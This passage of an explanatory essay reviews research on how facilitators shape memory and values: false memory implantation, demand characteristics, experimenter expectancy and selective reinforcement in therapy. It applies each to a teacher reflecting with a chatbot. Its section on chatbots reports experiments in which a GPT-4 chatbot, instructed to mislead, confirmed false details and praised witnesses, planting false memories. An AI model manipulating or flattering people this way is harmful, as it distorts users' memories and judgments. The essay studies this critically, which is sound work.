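| What counts | People (of 123) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The participant says they remember the event or believe it happened | 81 | 66% |
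| Coders judge that the participant remembers at least part of it | 43 | 35% |
| The participant says they remember it | 17 | 14% |
| Coders judge that the participant remembers most of it | 10 | 8% |
| The participant meets Andrews and Brewin's criteria | 5 | 4% |

Andrews and Brewin reached the last figure in steps, by excluding people who might have been drawing on a real experience, requiring a minimum number of the six details, and considering whether participants themselves claimed to remember.

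*Still Lost in the Mall*, a 2025 reply by Kimberley Wade and colleagues, objects that this rules out ordinary false memories. People reconstruct the past from fragments of real experience, general knowledge and guesswork, so a false memory of getting lost will usually contain pieces of real shopping trips. The reply adds that even a low rate can matter in practice.

Requiring some of the story's details is reasonable, because a vague image of a kind old lady is hardly a memory of getting lost. Excluding everyone with a similar real experience is harder to defend, because Andrews and Brewin report that these people clearly distinguished the real event from the suggested one. If they did, the real event doesn't explain why some of them also recalled parts of the suggested one, unless the original coders confused the two.

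The coding was also shaky. Kappa, a statistic that measures agreement between coders, is 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly. *Is It Time to Leave the Shopping Mall Behind?* (Szojka, Block and La Rooy, 2025) points out that kappa fell as low as 0.60 for the original team and 0.49 for the critics. The experiment also had no comparison group whom researchers asked about getting lost without giving them a relative's story. Some people in such a group might have offered a vague memory too.

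Researchers were already arguing about this before the Irish data. Brewin and Andrews had estimated that at most 15% of people were susceptible. In their view, as summarised in *The Psychologist*, participants learn to tell a plausible story about the event but often know it is not a memory. In *Misrepresentations and Flawed Logic About the Prevalence of False Memories*, Nash, Wade and colleagues (2016) replied that the true figure is higher. They added that false memories become richer and more common with each interview, so no laboratory rate can serve as an upper limit.

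For a court, the most relevant figure is probably the share of people who said they remembered the event, which was 14% in Ireland after two short interviews. Fewer people reported detailed memories of the whole event. But about two in three accepted a false statement about their own past when it came from a source they trusted.

### What it shows about memories of abuse

Szojka and colleagues argue that these experiments make false accusations of child sexual abuse look more common than they are. The experimenters supply a complete story, attribute it to a trusted witness and ask about it three times. Getting lost is also easy to imagine, because it happens in so many children's books and films. In 1999, Kathy Pezdek and Danelle Hodge tried to implant memories of getting lost and of being given an enema in children. Most of the children accepted neither, and the rest were far more likely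 to "remember" getting lost. Szojka and colleagues add that in cases of abuse that investigators have confirmed, about half of the children deny it when first asked.

These are good reasons not to apply a rate of 35%, or any other laboratory rate, to an allegation. But they mostly concern children, and the patients in recovered-memory therapy were adults. An adult who has read that her symptoms come from forgotten abuse may no longer find such abuse implausible. Scoboria and colleagues expect false memories of abuse to be harder to implant than false memories of a childhood prank. But they note that their participants were students under brief, fairly mild pressure, while some therapies use much stronger methods on people who are already distressed.

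The experiments show that suggestion can lead people to sincerely report an ordinary event that never happened. They do not establish how often therapy has produced sincere but false reports of abuse, and no ethical experiment could.

### How imagining can feel like remembering

The usual explanation for implanted memories is called source monitoring. People don't directly know where a mental image came from, so they judge from its qualities whether they remember it, imagined it or heard about it. Memories of real events tend to be vivid, detailed and easy to call up, while imagining usually takes noticeable effort. These cues work well most of the time, but they can fail after repeated imagining.

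In the mall experiment this could happen in stages. The participant hears the story and thinks it possible. She searches her memory and finds nothing, so she follows the interviewer's advice and pictures how it might have happened. She knows the shop and what her mother looked like then, so the picture is realistic. At the next interview the picture comes back quickly, without the effort of imagining it. She can no longer tell that she made it up, so she takes it for a memory.

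Suppose, using invented numbers, that when someone hears about an event from her childhood, a clear picture comes to mind 60% of the time if the event happened and 5% of the time if it did not. If she starts at even odds, a clear picture should make her 92% sure that the event happened. Now suppose that she has spent two interviews imagining the event, and that this raises the rates to 90% and 70%. A clear picture should now make her only 56% sure, but she mistakenly trusts its vividness as much as she did before.

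The pooled transcripts fit this account. In procedures that encouraged people to imagine the event, 37% formed a false memory, compared with 19% in procedures that did not. When the story included personal details, such as the name of a real teacher, 40% formed a false memory, compared with 24% when it did not.

Doctored photographs had a less obvious effect. Researchers in some studies showed participants a faked picture of themselves in a hot-air balloon. The rate was 26% with such a photograph and 34% without one. One explanation is that a photograph shows people what the event looked like, so they imagine less of it. The rate reached 46% when researchers used personal details and asked participants to imagine the event, but showed no photograph.

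Scoboria and colleagues warn against reading too much into these comparisons. The 423 people were not randomly assigned to the techniques, and the studies also differed in other ways, including the event they suggested. All the photograph results, for example, involve the balloon ride.

### How well the truth undoes it

At the end of the second Irish interview, the researcher told participants that one of the four stories was false and asked them to guess which. The shopping story was correctly chosen by 85%, compared with 79% in 1995 and the 25% expected from random guessing. More than half of the 43 people coded as having a false memory must have identified the false story once they knew there was one, even if everyone who chose wrongly was among those 43.

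This is encouraging, but the test was easy. Many of the real events were stories the family often told, so participants could identify the false one by elimination. Murphy and colleagues identified three people who had reported a memory from the first survey onwards and still claimed it after the researchers explained the deception. These three may really have got lost without their relative knowing.

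According to Burnell, Nash and colleagues (2022), in *Memories people no longer believe in can still affect them*, a memory can continue to influence people in both helpful and harmful ways after they stop believing in it.

An experimenter can also tell participants with authority that the researchers made the memory up, which a patient rarely hears from her therapist. In a conversation about values, perhaps nobody knows which ideas the facilitator supplied.

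### From a false past to a present preference

One group of experiments is closer to the question of values because the researchers measured what people wanted afterwards as well as what they believed. *The consequences of suggesting false childhood food events* (Bernstein, Scoboria and Arnold, 2015) combined eight of these experiments, with 1,369 participants. People first filled in questionnaires about their childhood experiences with food and, in most of the studies, their current tastes. About a week later, 832 of them received false feedback, supposedly based on their answers, such as that they had loved asparagus the first time they tried it or that egg salad had once made them sick. The others received none. Everyone then rated how likely it was that the event had happened and how much they liked the food.

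The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how far the suggestion changed people's belief about the past, and how far that belief went along with their present liking. They expressed each effect in standard deviations, a measure of how much people normally differ. The suggestion had an effect of 0.24 on belief, and belief had an effect of 0.26 on liking. Multiplying them gives the effect that passes through belief:

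0.24 × 0.26 ≈ 0.06

The total effect of the suggestion on liking was also 0.06, so almost none of it came through any other route. Believing the event had happened was enough, and also having a memory of it made little difference. Suggestions that someone had loved a food worked better than suggestions that it had made them sick.

An effect of 0.06 is very small, as one would expect from a single sentence of feedback. Liking the food may also explain the belief, rather than the reverse. The model controlled for what people had believed about the event at the start, but not for how much they had liked the food. Someone who already enjoys asparagus may find it easier to believe that she loved it as a child.

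Even so, the method is uncomfortably similar to giving someone an AI-written profile of their values. In both cases, a person answers questions and then receives a statement about herself that seems to follow from her answers. If a chatbot told the teacher that she had always enjoyed taking charge, she might well believe it, and believing the statement was enough to produce the effect in these experiments.

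### What has a counterpart in value reflection

People often reflect on their values by imagining. Coaches ask them to describe their ideal life, or a day in it ten years from now. The teacher's chatbot similarly asked how she would feel in five years if she had turned the job down. If she pictures herself as deputy head several times, the scene will come to mind more easily, and she could mistake that ease for a sign that she wants the job or has wanted it for a long time. This is a plausible extension of the memory research, but the implantation experiments did not test it.

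Imagining a future is also legitimate in a way that imagining a past event is not. The teacher's feelings when she pictures the deputy head's office are evidence of what appeals to her now, but picturing a shopping trip is no evidence that it happened. The risk would be smaller if she also pictured staying in the classroom in the same detail.

The chatbot that keeps returning to leadership is clearly doing something similar to repeated probing. It can also use personal details from earlier conversations, and the use of personal details was associated with higher rates of false memory in the pooled transcripts.

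Sometimes the memory research applies directly. A facilitator may ask, "When did you first notice that you liked leading people?" The question implies there was such a time. The teacher may search her childhood, find a blurred playground scene, fill in the missing details, and then offer it as proof that she held the value all along.

Other parts of the procedure are absent from a conversation with a chatbot. No relative testifies that the teacher values leadership, and a chatbot that suggests she does usually isn't lying. She can also reject the suggestion more easily than a story about herself at five, because she knows her current feelings better than a day she may have forgotten. The rates in these experiments are not estimates of how often a conversation creates a value, since there is no record to check a value against.

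### False memories from chatbots

Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, tested whether a chatbot could distort what witnesses remember. They showed 200 people a silent security video, two and a half minutes long, of an armed robbery. After a short break, they assigned 50 people at random to each of four conditions:

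- A control group went on without any questions.
- A survey group answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false detail.
- A third group answered the same questions from a chatbot that followed a fixed script and did not comment on the answers.
- A fourth group answered them from a chatbot running on GPT-4, which commented on each answer.

One question was whether there was a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot. Someone who is thinking about the camera may accept the car without noticing. Loftus, who worked on the study, told The Atlantic that slipping a falsehood into a seemingly unrelated question is one of the most powerful ways to alter a memory (*Chatbots Are Primed to Warp Reality*).

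The researchers had instructed the GPT-4 chatbot to support the false details. When a participant said yes to the question about the camera, the chatbot confirmed the answer, said the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle, and praised the person's attention to detail. When another participant doubted that any robber had a tattoo, it replied that this did not match the records. That participant later reported seeing a tattoo.

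Everyone then answered questions about the video, and most answered again a week later. The table gives the average share of the five false details that people accepted.

| Condition | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot with feedback | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The scripted chatbot did not differ reliably from the survey, so putting the questions in a chat window had no clear effect by itself. The increase came when the chatbot also responded to the answers. People who talked to the responsive chatbot were about twice as confident in their false answers as the control group, and they were still more confident a week later.

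The gap in false answers narrowed over the week, from about 26 percentage points to 16, because the control group's errors nearly doubled. The control group had received no misleading questions during the first stage, but the memory test asked whether they had seen things such as a tattoo, so the test itself may have planted some of the details.

These results show what a chatbot can do when its designers tell it to mislead, not what an ordinary chatbot does. Some of the false memories may also have been only beliefs, because Chan and colleagues counted a false memory whenever someone leaned towards yes on a seven-point scale. A participant who had just heard from a "police chatbot" that the records mentioned a tattoo might say yes out of trust, without picturing one. The Irish researchers asked about belief and memory separately and found a large difference.

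A later paper, *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), reports an experiment in which 180 people read a news-style article. Some then read an honest or a misleading summary of it, others discussed it with an honest or a misleading chatbot, and a control group did neither. The misleading chatbot produced the most false memories.

*Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) found that the misleading summary produced slightly more false memories than the control condition, but the difference could have been due to chance. People who had talked to the misleading chatbot also recalled fewer of the article's true points and were the least confident in their answers overall. In the robbery study, by contrast, the chatbot had raised people's confidence in false details, possibly because it was instructed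 to confirm and praise their answers. The second experiment tested people only on the same day, about articles that had no personal importance to them.

*Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn and Archiwaranguprok, 2024) studied how seeing AI-edited versions of images affects people's later recall of the originals. According to Deccan Herald's *AI doesn’t just lie, it can make you believe it*, people who saw any kind of altered version reported more false memories of the 24 original pictures, and AI-generated videos made from AI-generated images had the largest effect. The researchers had told participants at the outset that they would see AI-made content, but this general label did not prevent the errors.

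A difference in tasks may explain why this result differs from the balloon studies, in which false memories were less common with photographs. Participants who saw a faked childhood photograph had to come to believe that an entire event had happened, whereas these participants only had to confuse two similar pictures they had recently seen.

A chatbot's questions can also help people remember. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, witnesses gave an early account to a chatbot that asked straightforward questions, in line with guidance for human interviewers. A week later they recalled the event better than witnesses who had not described it to anyone, so the benefit may come from recalling the event promptly rather than from anything particular to the chatbot.

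## Answering to what the facilitator seems to expect

In the memory experiments, researchers supplied the false story or the false detail. A facilitator can also shape an answer without suggesting any content. If the teacher suspects that her chatbot treats ambition as a sign of maturity, she may start talking about ambition before the chatbot mentions it. Psychologists know this problem best from their own experiments, where participants try to work out what the researcher hopes to find.

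### The good subject

Martin Orne, a hypnosis researcher at Harvard Medical School, wanted to know whether people are more obedient under hypnosis than when awake. To test this, he needed a task that people who were awake would refuse or soon abandon. He never found one, as he recounts in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962).

In one attempt, each volunteer received about 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions to do on every sheet. The experimenter took away the volunteer's watch and promised to return eventually, but gave up after five and a half hours with the volunteer still working. In the next version, which was meant to be unbearable, volunteers picked up a card after each sheet, and every card told them to tear the sheet into at least 32 pieces and start another. They still tended to carry on for several hours. When asked later, they said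 it must have been an endurance test or something similar.

These were informal trials with three or four people per group, but a simpler comparison supports the same conclusion. Casual acquaintances asked to do five push-ups as a favour typically replied "Why?", while those who had first agreed to take part in an experiment replied "Where?"

Orne's explanation was that volunteers believe in research and want the study to succeed. They want to be good subjects, and many ask at the end whether they have ruined the experiment. So they try to work out what the study is meant to show and how they can help. Orne called all the cues that convey this "demand characteristics". They include campus gossip, the recruitment notice, the laboratory, the experimenter's manner and the procedure itself. Someone who takes the same test before and after a treatment will assume that the treatment ought to change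 the score. Using a values questionnaire before and after a session with a coach creates much the same expectation.

### From a cue to an answer

Corneille and Lush, in *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article*, point out that Orne later extended the idea to therapy, where a patient also has a role to play. They separate what a person believes the hypothesis to be, whether she wants to go along with it, and how she produces the expected response. In the teacher's conversation the chain might run like this:

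1. She notices a cue. The chatbot asks how she would feel in five years if she had turned the job down, but not how she would feel if she had taken it.
2. She guesses what the question is getting at, perhaps that people who pass up promotion regret it.
3. She wants to fit the guess, because she would like the session to go well or would like to come across as someone with drive.
4. She adjusts what she says, or what she feels.

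This influence can fail at any step. She may miss the cue, or wrongly guess that the chatbot is testing her loyalty to her pupils and lean towards staying in the classroom. She may also resent the push and resist it. Orne suspected that cues work best when they convey the purpose without making it obvious, because people who fully realise what the experimenter wants tend to try especially hard to be honest. If so, a chatbot that openly argued for the promotion might influence her less than one that asked sympathetic questions.

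He also thought people mostly respond to the cues without deciding to. In one of his hypnosis studies, the effect appeared only in people who could state his hypothesis. Whether participants understood the hypothesis was a better predictor of their behaviour than their own accounts of what they had done.

### A changed answer or a changed experience

Corneille and Lush distinguish three ways of meeting an expectation. A person can knowingly fake the response. She can deliberately imagine something and have real feelings about it, as people do when absorbed in a novel. Or she can produce the experience that the situation seems to call for without realising she is doing so, an ability they call phenomenological control.

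One example is a 1966 experiment in which people tasted distilled water and had to say whether it contained salt. It never did, but some reported tasting it, and in later interviews about 30% of participants said they would testify at a murder trial that they had. A few of them may have been showing off, but most had probably tasted something.

The difference matters a great deal for values. Suppose the teacher says "leadership" to please the chatbot, without believing it. The chatbot's record of her is wrong, but she can still make up her own mind. Now suppose instead that she pictures the deputy head's office and feels drawn to it, partly because the question makes it plain that she is expected to. That feeling would normally be good evidence of her priorities, but here the expectation has helped to produce it. Looking inward more carefully won't help her detect this, because she really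 does have the feeling.

Asking her again in private may not be enough either. To find out whether her feeling was shaped by what the facilitator seemed to expect, someone would have to ask her in a setting with different expectations, such as a conversation with a friend who hopes she will stay in the classroom.

### When the questioner does the expecting

Robert Rosenthal studied the other half of the problem, in which an expectation changes the behaviour of the person who holds it. Harris and Rosenthal, in *Interpersonal Expectancy Effects and Human Performance Research*, divide this into two steps. The expectation has to change what the questioner does, and that change has to affect the other person. A teacher who believes a pupil is bright may be warmer to him and teach him more, and he may then learn more. The main difference from Orne's account is that the pupil doesn't have to guess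 what the teacher expects.

In Rosenthal's best-known laboratory task, students acting as experimenters showed people photographs of faces and had them rate whether each person pictured had recently failed or succeeded, from −10 (failed badly) to +10 (succeeded). Other raters had already judged the faces neutral. Rosenthal and his colleague Kermit Fode told some of the students that earlier studies had found an average of +5, and told the others −5. *The Experimenter's Expectancy Effect* (Chow, 1994) reports that the students told +5 obtained an average of 4.05, and those told −5 obtained −0.95.

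In 1978 Rosenthal and Donald Rubin summarised 345 studies of such effects, in settings from inkblot tests to animal learning. The average effect was equivalent to a correlation of 0.33. With an effect of that size, two equal groups of questioners with opposite expectations would get results about 0.7 standard deviations apart on average.

Not everyone could reproduce the effect. In one early attempt that failed, participants could tell to some extent what their experimenter expected, but their answers did not follow. Chow also objected to the design. Rosenthal and Fode's students had only taken a measurement, whereas an experimenter compares two conditions. If a student's manner raises every rating by the same amount b, then

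(rating in condition 1 + b) − (rating in condition 2 + b) = rating in condition 1 − rating in condition 2

and the bias disappears from the result. Chow therefore gave 20 students a real comparison to run, with 24 smiling faces and 24 sad ones, and told them to expect an average of +5, 0 or −5. Their 146 participants rated the smiling faces higher, by 4.06, 4.21 and 3.33 points respectively. Those differences could easily be chance, and the overall ratings did not follow the expectations either.

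Chow's result is reassuring about experiments but much less so about values, because the teacher has one conversation with one facilitator and there is no second condition to subtract. Chow also acknowledges a possible reply, that expectations may matter only when the material is ambiguous. Smiling and sad faces are fairly easy to judge, but Rosenthal's neutral faces were harder, as are the priorities of someone who can't tell whether she wants a job.

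Many psychologists have reported that primes, which are subtle reminders of a social idea, can change how people behave. Gilder and Heerey (2018), in *The role of experimenter belief in social priming*, failed to find the expected effect when neither the participant nor the experimenter knew who had received which prime. They then varied the prime and the experimenter's belief about it separately. Across four experiments, the belief changed participants' behaviour and the prime did not. Participants also perceived the experimenter differently depending on what the experimenter believed, so the belief had probably shown in a short conversation beforehand.

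### Finding out what people guessed

Orne's most direct method was to ask participants afterwards what they thought the study was about. He warned that this is difficult because both sides have a reason to avoid the subject. A participant who admits to having seen through the study may spoil her data, and the experimenter doesn't want to lose it. Orne called this a pact of ignorance. He advised starting with a very general question, encouraging a guess instead of accepting "I don't know", and using an interviewer who had not seen how the participant behaved. Most students then had quite definite ideas.

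Asking participants afterwards whether they knew the hypothesis can fail badly. In Nichols and Maner's *The good-subject effect* (2008), participants learned the hypothesis at the start and tended to confirm it, depending partly on their attitude to the experimenter. According to Corneille and Lush, none of them admitted in the interview afterwards to having known it. That makes low figures hard to interpret. *A fragile effect* reports an experiment on whether imagining the future makes people more patient about money. Only 15% of 82 participants correctly identified the prediction, which the paper treats as evidence against demand characteristics. It is safer to read the 15% as a minimum, because other participants may have known the prediction without saying so.

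Questions meant to measure whether people understood a study's purpose can also create that awareness. In 1969, Page used a 17-item questionnaire and found that attitudes appeared to be conditioned only in people who had understood the study's purpose. The psychologist whose work he was criticising replied that such a thorough questionnaire practically required people to say they had seen through the study.

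To avoid these problems, Orne also questioned people who had never taken part. He explained the procedure to them, showed them the materials, and asked what they thought the experimenter was trying to prove and how they would have responded. If their answers match what real participants did, guessing the experimenter's aim may be enough to explain the participants' behaviour.

He also asked people who could not enter hypnosis, called simulators, to pretend to be hypnotised in front of a hypnotist who did not know which subjects were pretending. They fooled even well-trained hypnotists. This shows that someone with no special state of mind could have produced the same behaviour from the cues alone, so the behaviour is not evidence of a special state, though the result does not prove that the other subjects were pretending. In a test of an AI coach, people who only read its questions could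 likewise try to predict which values its users will report.

Orne also tested the cues without the treatment. Researchers at the time were reporting that people deprived of sights and sounds had strange experiences. Orne and Karl Scheibe put volunteers in a well-lit, fairly quiet room for four hours with comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich, but gave them the alarming release forms and red panic button of a real deprivation study. Ten other people also spent four hours there, without the button, believing they were the control group. The two groups differed in the predicted direction on 13 of 14 measures, and six of those differences passed a lenient statistical test.

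### How strong the effect is

Most of these demonstrations are small and old. A larger body of evidence comes from experiments in which researchers tell some participants the hypothesis and see whether their answers change. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* (Coles, Wyatt and Frank, 2025) combined 252 effects from 52 such studies. On average, responses moved towards the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations, which means a typical person who was told the hypothesis would answer more in line with it than about 58% of those who were not.

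The effects vary widely around the average. Coles and colleagues estimate that a new effect could fall anywhere from 0.89 in the direction of the hypothesis to 0.46 against it. If the effects follow a bell curve, roughly a quarter of them go against the hypothesis. Subtracting a fixed amount therefore can't correct for demand.

The most recent large test found even less of an effect. Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,252 experienced American survey-takers for *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*. In one experiment, participants divided a dollar with a stranger. In another, they imagined being a vet who infects laboratory animals to find cures, and decided whether to quit. In the third, they rated their warmth towards people who shared their politics, before and after seeing images shown too small and too briefly to have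 much effect. Each participant was randomly given a cue that the researchers expected a higher response, a cue that they expected a lower one, or no cue.

| What the researchers measured | Higher expected | Control | Lower expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought the hypothesis was generous giving | 57% | 14% | 7% |
| Average gift | 35 cents | 32 cents | 31 cents |
| Thought the hypothesis was that people would quit | 85% | 61% | 32% |
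| Chose to quit | 58% | 55% | 53% |
| Thought the hypothesis was more warmth | 60% | 31% | 25% |
| Change in warmth (100-point scale) | +0.04 | +0.14 | −0.19 |

Participants reached the second step of the chain, understanding what the researchers expected, but still answered much as they would have without the cues. Pooled across the three experiments, the effect of a cue was very unlikely to be larger than 0.2 standard deviations in either direction. Woodley and colleagues were trying to validate a method for reducing demand effects, but could not find any to reduce.

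The economists De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) reach a similar view in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, concluding that the likely impact is limited and that good design normally deals with it. By contrast, *Addressing Demand Artifacts in Psychological Research (and Beyond)* reviews support for such effects in fields from clinical psychology to neuroscience, and stresses that they usually come from subtle cues that researchers have not noticed. Woodley and colleagues concede that a sentence announcing the hypothesis is a poor imitation of such cues.

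The teacher is better protected than a survey participant in one respect, because she came for her own benefit and has little reason to do the chatbot a favour. But Woodley and colleagues suggest that their participants held steady because they were anonymous, had no rapport with the researcher and may already have had clear views on generosity, animals and politics, and they expect people to be more susceptible when a task is ambiguous. The teacher, by contrast, is in a friendly exchange about a question she finds hard to answer.

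People with a personal stake can also answer against what they think the facilitator expects. Woodley and colleagues cite a study in which habitual players of violent video games played down their aggression when they thought the researchers wanted to link it to the games. A teacher who dislikes careerists might similarly play down her ambition if she thought the facilitator expected it, and end up more attached to the classroom than before.

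### What changes when the facilitator is a chatbot

Social desirability, the wish to give answers that make one look good, ought to weaken when no person is listening. The meta-analysis by Coles and colleagues gives this some indirect support, since it found smaller demand effects online than in person. But online surveys are not conversations, and people may go along with a hypothesis because they want to help rather than to look good. Corneille and Lush report that in the experiment by Nichols and Maner, people who scored higher on social desirability were less likely to go along with the hypothesis. Frankness also doesn't protect the teacher from steering. If she tells a chatbot things she would hide from a colleague, she may also be less guarded about what it asks next.

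People look for intentions behind a chatbot's messages. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) studied 22 people who talked with a chatbot named Day. Some felt that it was pushing the conversation forward, and half set out to test it. One told it "I love you" to see whether it had human traits, and another invented a story in which Spider-Man was a Confederate president to see whether the chatbot would question it. These users were examining a piece of technology, not trying to say what it seemed to expect. Someone who has come for advice about her career may be more cooperative.

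Users form some expectations before the first message. *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023) reports that people given a negative description of an AI system still performed better and gave higher ratings when they believed it was helping them. The paper argues that demand characteristics cannot explain this, because participants went against the description. That rules out the description as the source of the demand, but not what participants had already heard about AI, which Corneille and Lush would count among the cues. A user who assumes that an AI can see patterns she can't may likewise expect its questions to point to a particular conclusion, and adopt it.

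A chatbot can also have something like Rosenthal's half of the problem. Developers usually give the model a system prompt, which is instructions that the user doesn't see, and many products add a stored profile of the user. The model bases its replies on this text as well as the conversation. Even if the model doesn't believe anything about the teacher, a profile that describes the teacher as ambitious makes it more likely to ask about leadership, just as a therapist who suspected abuse asked more about childhood.

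The robbery experiment by Chan and colleagues shows that a chatbot's hidden instructions can matter, but it tested memory, and the chatbot was told to mislead people. We can't infer from it how a sincere but mistaken profile would affect a conversation about values. To find out, researchers would have to give the same chatbot different profiles of similar people and compare the values those people reported.

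A chatbot is easier to check than a therapist in one way. A therapist's expectation can show in a glance that nobody records, whereas everything a text chatbot conveys during a conversation is in the transcript. Its developer can also read the system prompt and the stored profile, but the user normally sees only the transcript. An entry in the profile can lead to more entries like it. A GROW student who picked "being successful" from the coach's examples in the first week may hear about it again when she sets her goals. If she then agrees that success matters to her, the coach records a second statement, but she may only have been agreeing with the first.

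## How a listener's approval shapes what a person says

A facilitator also influences people through its reactions to what they say. The teacher's chatbot called her wish for influence admirable and did not respond to her remark about the classroom. If it keeps doing this, she may talk more about influence and less about her pupils. Psychologists call it selective reinforcement when a listener responds more warmly to some statements than to others and the speaker then makes the favoured ones more often.

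### Rogers's unguided client

The American psychologist Carl Rogers thought a therapist could avoid guiding people in this way. In *Significant Aspects of Client-Centered Therapy* (1946), he advised therapists to give up advice, interpretation and persuasion, and even questions and reassurance. Instead, they should restate the feelings a client has expressed, to show that they understand and accept those feelings. This acceptance "involves neither approval nor disapproval". Rogers believed that a client in a warm and safe relationship can work out the next steps "quite unguided". He first called the approach nondirective therapy, and later client-centred therapy.

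Rogers also reported that clients tend to go through the same stages. In the cases analysed by the researcher Snyder, clients first expressed their feelings, then gained insight, and then made increasingly positive choices. Rogers took this pattern as a sign that clients have forces for growth within them. But it could also arise because therapists with the same training respond more warmly to the same kinds of statement, and their clients learn to make them.

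The method involves some selection in any case. Rogers quotes a trainee who counts it as a beginner's mistake to reflect the content of a client's words instead of the feeling. So if a client mentions both her salary and her sadness, the therapist will tend to reflect the sadness.

### Truax's test on Rogers's own recordings

In 1966 Charles Truax tested the claim on recordings of a long, successful therapy that Rogers himself had conducted. The coding went roughly like this:

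1. Truax took short excerpts from sessions throughout the therapy, each with something the client said and Rogers's reply.
2. Clinical psychologists rated the client's words for nine classes of statement. These included insight, ambiguity, anxiety, work on the client's problems, and similarity to Rogers's own way of speaking.
3. They also rated the empathy, warmth and directiveness of the replies, which Truax treated as possible reinforcers.
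4. For each class, Truax checked whether Rogers replied differently when the client showed more of it, and whether it became more frequent as the therapy went on.

Rogers responded differently to five of the nine classes. For example, he tended to respond more favourably when the client showed insight. Four of those five classes became more frequent, compared with one of the four to which he responded evenly.

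This evidence is suggestive but weak. If five of the nine classes had increased for reasons unconnected with Rogers's replies, an overlap at least this large would occur by chance one time in six. Truax also studied only one client and one therapist, in a case that went well. If insight normally grows in successful therapy, as Snyder's stages suggest, it might have grown even if Rogers had responded to every statement in the same way. A stronger test would have the therapist start favouring different statements partway through, to see whether the client's statements shifted too.

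Client-centred therapists can reply that a clear statement is easier to answer with precise empathy than a vague one, so Rogers may have understood some statements better without approving of them. That is plausible, but people like to feel understood, and the client could have learned from that feeling alone which statements were well received.

Another reply is that nondirective therapists never promised to have no influence. *体験的療法はクライエント中心療法からの新たな発展か* (2016), a Japanese article on how client-centred therapy developed, argues that Rogers opposed manipulating and controlling clients but saw influencing them as a separate matter. *非指示性に関するCainとGrantの論争* (中田, 今林 and colleagues, 2015) describes a related dispute between two therapists, David Cain and Barry Grant. Cain treats nondirectiveness as a way to help clients grow, which a therapist should set aside when it isn't helping. Grant values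 it as a form of respect for the client, whatever it achieves. Cain objects that this idea of respect comes from the therapist, who can't be sure it is good for the client.

If Grant is right, Truax's result doesn't undermine the ideal, because a therapist can respect a client and still influence her by accident. But Rogers also made the factual claim that clients find their way without guidance, and the result counts somewhat against that. A listener can steer someone without intending to, so the factual claim is the important one for value reflection.

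### Rewarding plural nouns

In an experiment published in 1955, the psychologist Joel Greenspoon asked students to say whatever single words came to mind. With some students, he murmured "mmm-hmm" after every plural noun, and they went on to say more plurals than students who heard no such response. Hardly any of them could tell him what he had been rewarding, so it seemed that a listener's approval could change what people say without their noticing.

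Don Dulany challenged this in 1961. He found that many participants wrongly thought the "mmm-hmm" meant they should stay within one category of things. Someone who hears "mmm-hmm" after "diamonds" may carry on with "rubies" and "pearls", which are also plurals. She is deliberately seeking approval, but the experimenter would record her as unaware because she wouldn't mention plural nouns. Charles Spielberger and others then questioned participants more thoroughly and found that learning occurred mainly in those who had noticed a connection.

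As with Page's questionnaire, the thorough questioning may have revealed the connection to participants. They might also have noticed it only because their speech had already changed. The experiments did not settle whether the awareness or the change came first, but Dulany's point applies well to the teacher. She might decide that detailed answers are wanted, and give the most detail on the subject the chatbot has just praised. She would be trying to answer well, unaware that the praise had narrowed the conversation.

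Opinions are very different from isolated words, so William Verplanck studied them in ordinary conversation, also in 1955. He had students talk with people who did not know they were in an experiment. For part of the conversation, the student agreed with or paraphrased every opinion the other person expressed. All 24 speakers gave opinions more often during that part, and most gave fewer once the student stopped. This would be a problem for Rogers's method, which relies on paraphrase. But when Nathan Azrin and colleagues repeated the study in 1961, they found that some of their student experimenters had departed from the procedure or made up data. The evidence from conversation is therefore less reliable than Verplanck's result suggests.

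None of these experiments tested whether people's values changed. Someone can talk about influence for twenty minutes because the listener seems interested, and care about it no more than before. A facilitator who treats the amount of talk as a measure of importance would then overstate how much the person cares about influence. A chatbot that writes its summary from the transcript could easily make this mistake.

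### Clients who come to share their therapist's values

Therapy lasts longer than an experiment, and researchers have measured clients' values before and after it. In 1955 the psychologist David Rosenthal gave 12 patients and their therapists a questionnaire about their moral values on sex, aggression and authority. The patients who seemed most improved had moved towards their therapists' values, while those who had not improved tended to move away from them.

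In a 1990 research review, Timothy Kelly found that therapy clients often moved toward their therapists' values, and that therapists tended to rate those who did as more improved. Kelly and Hans Strupp studied 36 pairs of patients and therapists in 1992 and again found a link between patients taking on their therapist's values and the therapist's rating of success.

That rating is partly circular. A therapist who values independence may see a client's growing independence as a sign of health, and so count agreement with herself as recovery. Suppose that 50 of her 100 clients come to share her values and 50 don't, and that 25 in each group really get better. She recognises all 50 real improvements, but she also counts ten clients who share her values and haven't got better as improved, because they now sound sensible to her. She will report improvement in 70% of the clients who came to share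 her values and 50% of those who didn't, although sharing her values had nothing to do with getting better.

Kelly's review linked clients' adoption of their therapist's values to improvement, but mainly when therapists rated the improvement themselves. One would expect this if therapists partly based their ratings on whether clients agreed with them. To avoid this bias, someone who doesn't know the therapist's values has to judge the outcome.

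A client's values can also move closer to her therapist's without the therapist influencing her. People often start therapy at a bad time, when their answers may be unusually extreme, and drift back towards the average later. Suppose a client rates the importance of independence at 9 out of 10 before therapy and 7 afterwards, and her therapist rates it at 5. She has moved two points closer to her therapist, but also to therapists she never met who answered 5. Better evidence of influence would be that she moved further towards her own therapist than towards other therapists.

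### Selective reflection in motivational interviewing

Some counsellors respond selectively on purpose. William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed motivational interviewing for people who are undecided about a change, such as cutting down on drinking. The counsellor listens and restates what the person says, much as Rogers did, but chooses which parts to restate.

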